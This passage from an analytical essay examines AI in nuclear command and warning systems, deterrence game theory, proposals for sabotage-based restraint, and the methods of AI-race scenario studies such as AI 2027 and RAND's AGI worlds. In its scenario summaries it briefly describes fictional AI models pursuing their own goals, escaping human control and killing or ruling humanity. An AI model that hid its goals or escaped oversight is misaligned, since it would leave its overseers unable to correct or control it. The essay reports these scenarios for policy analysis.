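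Restraint is harder to maintain when a state wants its nuclear weapons for more than retaliation. The United States promises to defend allies, and some of its planners think this requires credible limited strikes or the ability to destroy many of an enemy's weapons before they are launched. Both depend on speed and up-to-date targeting. If a rival could adjust its plans every few minutes while American staff needed a day, allies might doubt the promise even if American submarines were safe from attack. A rival that wrongly believed it had an advantage could also be dangerous. It might push harder in a crisis over Taiwan or the Baltic states because it trusted software that had worked only in exercises.

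On balance, restraint in the command system seems to put a state at little disadvantage if it has a secure force and modest aims, but at a large one if it wants to fight and control a limited nuclear war. Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600, according to Daily Sabah, so none of them needs perfect software to threaten devastating retaliation. Pakistan and North Korea have far less room for error, and advice that suits the United States may not suit them.

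In the repeated game, each state's threat to deploy deters the other from cheating, but a secure force can undermine that threat. Suppose a secure force gives a state a payoff of 2 instead of 0 when it alone holds back. If that state catches its rival cheating, it gets 2 by continuing to hold back and only 1 by deploying, so its threat to deploy isn't believable. It would need some other penalty, such as trade sanctions or publishing what its spies had found. This matters less if the rival's force is also secure, because then neither side gains much from cheating.

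### Sabotage instead of agreement

Some analysts think restraint could hold without agreements. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which concerns superintelligence rather than warning software. A state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, for example by hacking, and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Fear of sabotage would restrain every state, as fear of retaliation does with nuclear weapons.

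The main objection is that sabotage needs a clear trigger. AI progress is gradual and partly secret, unlike a nuclear explosion, so a government could attack too early, too late or by mistake. The problem is worse with nuclear command. There would be no giant data centre to watch, the saboteur would face the same detection delay as a treaty inspector, and the target would be the system that a nuclear state relies on to retaliate. That state's leaders could easily mistake the intrusion for the first stage of an attack, or respond by automating retaliation, as some of Schneider's teams did.

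## Other scenario studies and the limits of the method

Most scenario studies of AI races concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They examine what would happen if a company or government built artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and nuclear weapons appear mainly as one way the resulting conflict could end badly. Studies of AI in the forces of nuclear states are rarer. The two kinds of study concern different choices, though they are easy to confuse because both deal with a race and some form of control. Racing to build superintelligence is a separate decision from putting software in warning centres, so a government that gave up superintelligence could still install an unreliable missile classifier.

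### Two fictional crises over Taiwan

Johnson's (2024) *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* is the study closest in its concerns to the IST exercise. He invents two crises over Taiwan in which AI-enabled weapons help turn a minor conflict between the United States and China into a nuclear one. In the first, threats and counter-threats lead to a limited nuclear exchange that neither side intended.

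The paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s, is that a stable nuclear balance may encourage smaller wars. Johnson compares two explanations. In the red-line model, leaders risk a small war because they trust both sides to stop well short of nuclear use, which implies a negligible chance of escalation to all-out nuclear war. In the brinkmanship model, that chance is real, and leaders risk a small war because the danger of losing control may frighten the other side into concessions. Johnson thinks AI increases this danger by speeding up war and reducing human control.

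Johnson has good reasons for using fiction. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, nuclear powers have never fought each other with AI, and historical studies rely heavily on two rivalries, the American-Soviet and the Indian-Pakistani. He wants his crises to "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the assumptions of the red-line model. They can illustrate its weak points, but it is hard to see how a story could test it. In both the red-line and brinkmanship models, a small war might escalate. The models differ on how likely that is, and an author can make an unlikely event happen as easily as a likely one. Johnson's claim that the scenarios support the brinkmanship model is therefore too strong. Both crises also involve AI-enabled weapons, so comparing them can't show how much the AI adds to the danger.

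### Races to build superintelligence

About two weeks before the IST workshop, a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held a similar one in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published in 2026, built their worlds from three variables. These were how capable AI is by 2030 (five levels), whether people can control it (yes or no), and whether many developers, a few or only one are at the frontier. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five worlds:

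- AI stalls at roughly its present level but spreads widely.
- AI approaches human ability, and societies come to depend on it.
- Several rivals have superintelligences that they can control.
- A single company or state has one that it can control.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons are a side issue in these worlds. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list nuclear missile launch and personal companionship among the areas where governments may need to limit AI. In the second world, AI might suddenly enable a state to find and destroy mobile nuclear weapons, which would undermine deterrence.

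The RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) uses a literature review and 26 interviews to construct eight worlds on two axes. The first is whether one actor or several develop AGI, and the second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. The second axis ranks the worlds by national power, and a world that is good for the United States isn't necessarily safe.

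AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a single detailed story with two endings. In the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company finds evidence that its best model is pursuing its own goals, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the race ending, the people in charge keep using the model, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, they stop using it and build more transparent models, and the United States keeps its lead by pooling its companies' computing power. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

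Kokotajlo's team dated its predictions, so people can check them. When it graded its 2025 predictions in early 2026, it found that numerical measures of progress had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If that pace continued, the decision that separates the endings would come about 46 months after publication, in early 2029, instead of after 30 months as in the story. The grades cover only events before the endings separate, so they can help readers judge the team's timing but not whether slowing down would save lives.

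*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) started with 14 aspects of the future rather than a few worlds. These included the speed of progress, the intensity of the race, technical safety and international governance, and each had three or four possible states. Experts rated how likely each state was and how much it would matter. They were less certain about a single powerful AI agent than about a world of many interacting systems, and increasingly concerned about AI that seeks influence. Nuclear weapons come up only in the study's background, which mentions that AI in supporting systems such as supply chains could weaken states' trust in deterrence.

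### What control depends on

| Study | Subject | Method | What mainly separates good outcomes from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | War between nuclear powers | Two fictional crises | Whether people can still stop escalation |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Frontier AI | Three variables, five worlds, a workshop | Whether anyone can control superintelligence, and then who does |
| Pavel and colleagues | AGI and world power | Two axes, eight worlds, interviews | Whose power grows |
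| AI 2027 | Frontier AI | One story, two endings | Whether the leading developer stops in time and can afford to |
| Kilian and colleagues | Advanced AI in general | 14 dimensions, an expert survey | The combination of technology, competition and safeguards |

Nobody in this group thinks using less AI is enough on its own. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that one country could hold its use of AI at the level it considers best, because its competitors face the same pressure to use more. On this view, countries would need an agreement to use less AI. That may well be right for whole economies and armed forces, where a country that falls behind loses growth and influence, but it is much less convincing for nuclear command, where a state with a secure second strike could refuse a warning classifier and lose little.

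The scenarios also differ in how agreements turn out. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that a coordinated ban on AGI, if it worked, could leave the world "highly prosperous" and less precarious, though it would be hard to maintain. Pavel and colleagues describe a treaty, adopted after a serious AI accident, that both the United States and China evade because the technology promises such a large advantage. Patchy verification leaves each suspicious of the other.

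In AI 2027, a technical lead makes the slowdown possible. In one of the RAND scenarios, though, an American lead frightens China so much that it considers threatening Taiwan with force, which Pavel and colleagues compare to Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor. A lead can give one government time for safety work and its rival a reason to attack, so a scenario that follows only one of these effects will mislead.

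A participant in Ottawa observed that the riskiest worlds were those with superintelligence "in fewest hands". Pavel and colleagues also describe a world in which nearly everyone can build AGI, where the danger is that criminals, companies and hostile states all use it at once. These views are compatible if risk is high both when very few people control the technology and when nearly everyone does, but neither study is designed to find a safe level in between.

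The studies are most alike in how they treat competition. In Ottawa's last scenario, careful developers lose to reckless ones. In a RAND scenario where AGI systems escape human control, companies and states that adopt them cautiously fall behind. In AI 2027, development continues because of the Chinese rival. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams read one another's work. Pavel and colleagues cite AI 2027 among the detailed scenarios that came before theirs, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both AI 2027 and *The Manhattan Trap*.

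### What two axes leave out

A two-axis table is easy to remember, which helps busy officials. But its designers must choose two variables and then set all the others within each scenario, where readers are less likely to notice them. In the IST exercise, this made it impossible to separate the effect of using less AI from the effect of agreements.

Pavel and colleagues call centralisation "perhaps the most crucial factor" in how AGI develops, but RAND's table of eight worlds can't show that it makes any outcome more likely. The table's second axis is the outcome itself, and they wrote a story for every box, so centralised and decentralised development each lead to all four outcomes. The claim comes from the interviews and may still be true. Pavel and colleagues do acknowledge that the axes aren't fully independent and that their interviewees, mostly AI experts, may have shared blind spots.

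Using three variables helped the Ottawa team only a little, because they discarded most of their 30 combinations. They left out worlds in which fairly limited AI is also hard to control, on the grounds that weaker systems should be easier to control and that people adopt reliable systems more widely. This is a reasonable choice for studying superintelligence. For nuclear command it removes the most relevant case, a modest classifier that nobody fully understands and that a government installs anyway. (Some of that danger returns in the second world, where armed forces deploy agents that are "not fully reliable".)

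None of the frontier-AI studies varies how vulnerable each country's nuclear forces are, although that may determine whether a false alarm gives a country reason to launch. They also omit leaders' beliefs. In a collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Pavel and colleagues define a halt to AGI development as having no effect on geopolitics. Yet in one of their two halt scenarios, China considers using force over Taiwan, partly because it fears falling permanently behind in AGI.

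Kilian and colleagues' list gives a sense of how much a small table hides. They calculate 15,116,544 possible combinations. Even a table with 16 boxes, using two of their aspects with four states each, would put about 945,000 combinations in every box, and the author of a scenario picks one of them to stand for the rest. (Their multiplication seems to cover 46 possible states, not the 47 they report. With 47, there would be about 20 million combinations.)

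Their method, general morphological analysis, reduces the number of possible futures by checking whether pairs of conditions are consistent. If a very rapid jump in capability is inconsistent with a particular kind of technology, for example, analysts can discard every future that contains both. There are only about 1,000 pairs to check. This is a sensible way to find contradictions, though it misses cases in which any two of three conditions can be true together but all three can't.

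The experts' ratings are harder to combine. Kilian and colleagues average the likelihood ratings of the two states in each pair. If one state has a 90 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, but the chance that both occur can't be higher than 10 per cent. Such an average may help to sort futures for discussion, but it isn't an estimate of how likely they are. Somebody also still has to reduce the map to a few scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also used morphological analysis and expert consultation in *Advanced AI*, and ended up with five scenarios.

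### Why detailed stories seem likely

In one invented route to nuclear war through AI, a nuclear state installs AI in its warning system, and its rival does the same. A serious crisis then breaks out between them, and one of the systems reports an attack that isn't happening. The leaders believe the report and launch.

Suppose each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, which is far too high for the last two. The chance of the whole story is then

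0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or 17 per cent.

Each step in the story is more likely than not, but the story as a whole is quite unlikely. Adding a detail never makes a story more probable. Readers tend to feel that it does, because details explain how one event leads to the next. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Experience with forecasting doesn't stop people from judging a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14 per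 cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion followed by a suspension, although the first event includes every case of the second.

The fallacy also affects reassuring stories, such as one in which all nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of critical functions. If each state had an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all nine did would be 63 per cent. A calm, one-paragraph description of that world can hide the fact that it needs nine separate successes.

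A disaster can be more likely than any one detailed account of it, because there may be many ways for it to happen. Ten mutually exclusive scenarios with a 2 per cent chance each together give a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A vivid scenario can make people overestimate the chance of the events it describes and forget the other ways a disaster could happen.

### How premises decide the answer

AI 2027 has one ending in which the company stops using a suspect model and one in which it doesn't. The slowdown works only because the company's researchers then manage to build a trustworthy replacement before China catches up. If they had failed, the same decision might have led to disaster a year later, so comparing the endings doesn't separate the effect of the decision from that of good luck.

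Much the same is true of two of RAND's centralised worlds. In one, engineers succeed in making AGI do what they want, and the United States prospers. In the other, they fail, and groups of AGI systems take control. Pavel and colleagues state this assumption openly in each case and encourage readers to weigh its plausibility. That is good practice, but it also means that readers learn nothing from a world's ending that they couldn't have worked out from the assumptions.

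Informed people can start with opposite assumptions about whether speed makes an AI race more dangerous. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge one another. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Either of them could write a convincing scenario of an AI race, but the endings would be quite different.

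Workshop participants rarely get to dispute such assumptions. The designers of the IST exercise asked people not to challenge the scenario. The Ottawa organisers had participants discuss a superintelligence that its owner can control, although Cass-Beggs and da Mota think human control of superintelligence is highly unlikely. They included this scenario because some companies and officials are counting on such control. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which an acute crisis has already happened when participants start. With somebody playing the national security adviser, they work out what the crisis means for the United States.

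The answers are therefore conditional on each scenario coming about. When people in Ottawa named nuclear confrontation as the main risk of an American monopoly on superintelligence, they weren't saying that such a war was likely. Suppose experts give a frightening world a 30 per cent risk of nuclear war, but that world has only a 1 per cent chance of coming about. That world adds 0.3 percentage points to the total risk. A less frightening world with a 60 per cent chance of coming about and a 2 per cent risk of war adds 1.2 points, four times as much. A workshop that asks only about the risk within each world would lead a government to focus on the first world instead of the second.

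Participants' answers also reflect who they are. The Ottawa group debated the benefits as well as the dangers of an American monopoly, but found no benefits in a Chinese monopoly on the same technology, which one participant called "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some participants described the United States as Canada's ally and expected shared values to reduce the risk. They may be right about the difference, but a workshop in Beijing could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The IST workshop's American viewpoint could have skewed its answers in the same way.

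### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Experiments on this have had mixed results. Paul Schoemaker, who studied decision-making and worked on scenarios at Shell, reported in 1993 that students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. The effect depended on whether the students found the scenarios believable. He suggested that the method uses one bias to correct another, because detail makes a story seem more likely than it is, which leads overconfident people to take it seriously.

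Philip Tetlock reported less encouraging results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), where a scenario exercise did not make experts' forecasts more accurate. He had experts consider possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, then work through more detailed scenarios for each. They raised their probabilities for nearly everything they had imagined, until the total was well over 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

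In field experiments that Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published in 2015, experts judged long-term transport investments before and after using several scenarios. Their confidence did not change in any consistent way, but they became more favourable to investments that suited the scenarios they had seen, and more inclined to choose flexible options. Flexibility is useful when the future is uncertain. However, because the particular scenarios affected the experts' judgments, whoever writes the scenarios has considerable influence over the decision.

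These studies suggest that scenarios are better at widening people's thinking than at helping them judge what is likely. None of the participants was deciding about nuclear weapons, and the most important experiment, comparing real governments' decisions with and without scenario exercises, would be hard to run. Organisers could still do more by asking participants for probabilities before and after the workshop, checking that these add up to 100 per cent, and publishing any changes. The changes could show whether participants became more worried about the scenario they had discussed.

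### What scenarios can still do

The best defence of scenarios is that their authors don't offer them as forecasts. Pavel and colleagues borrow from assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which analysts list the assumptions behind a plan and look for signs that one is failing. A defence ministry could apply this to a policy of human control. Its assumptions might be that officers can still read raw sensor data, that two warning systems don't share software, and that a leader can safely wait. A scenario in which one of these assumptions fails can persuade officials to check it, even if the rest of the story is far-fetched.

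Scenarios can also help find policies that are worthwhile in several worlds. Suppose that keeping two warning systems separate costs 1 unit, prevents 20 units of expected harm in the arms-race world and does nothing elsewhere. The separation is worth paying for if the chance of the arms-race world is more than 5 per cent. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 10 or 60 per cent can still agree on the policy.

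Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their proposals in this way. Their "no regrets" policies should help in most or all worlds, and include limiting AI in key military decisions, hardening computer systems and preparing joint emergency responses. Their "necessary bets" matter mainly in one world. For example, joint international limits on AI in nuclear missile launch are meant for the world in which AI approaches human ability. A participant in Ottawa compared preparing for superintelligence to building wheelchair ramps, which also turned out to help people with prams.

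But they then recommend pursuing both kinds as soon as possible, because the stakes are so high and AI may develop suddenly. This gives up much of the benefit of sorting them, and some of the bets conflict. One would speed up AI adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while another would set international limits on adoption, and a government can't fully do both. Even some "no regrets" policies look doubtful. Giving more people access to computing power might help if AI stalls, but it could be dangerous if widely available models are a small step from superintelligence.

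Early indicators are probably the most practical product of a scenario exercise. Participants in Ottawa wanted objective measures of AI progress and advance agreement on how to respond when a measure crosses a threshold. The IST designers asked what would have to happen before 2030 for each world to come about. For the arms-race world, this might include a cut in the testing required for warning software or an order to update target lists automatically. Indicators of silent drift, such as the number of analysts who still examine raw data and how often officers reject the software's assessment, would have to come from inside a government. A ministry could collect both figures every year even if it did not know which world was developing.
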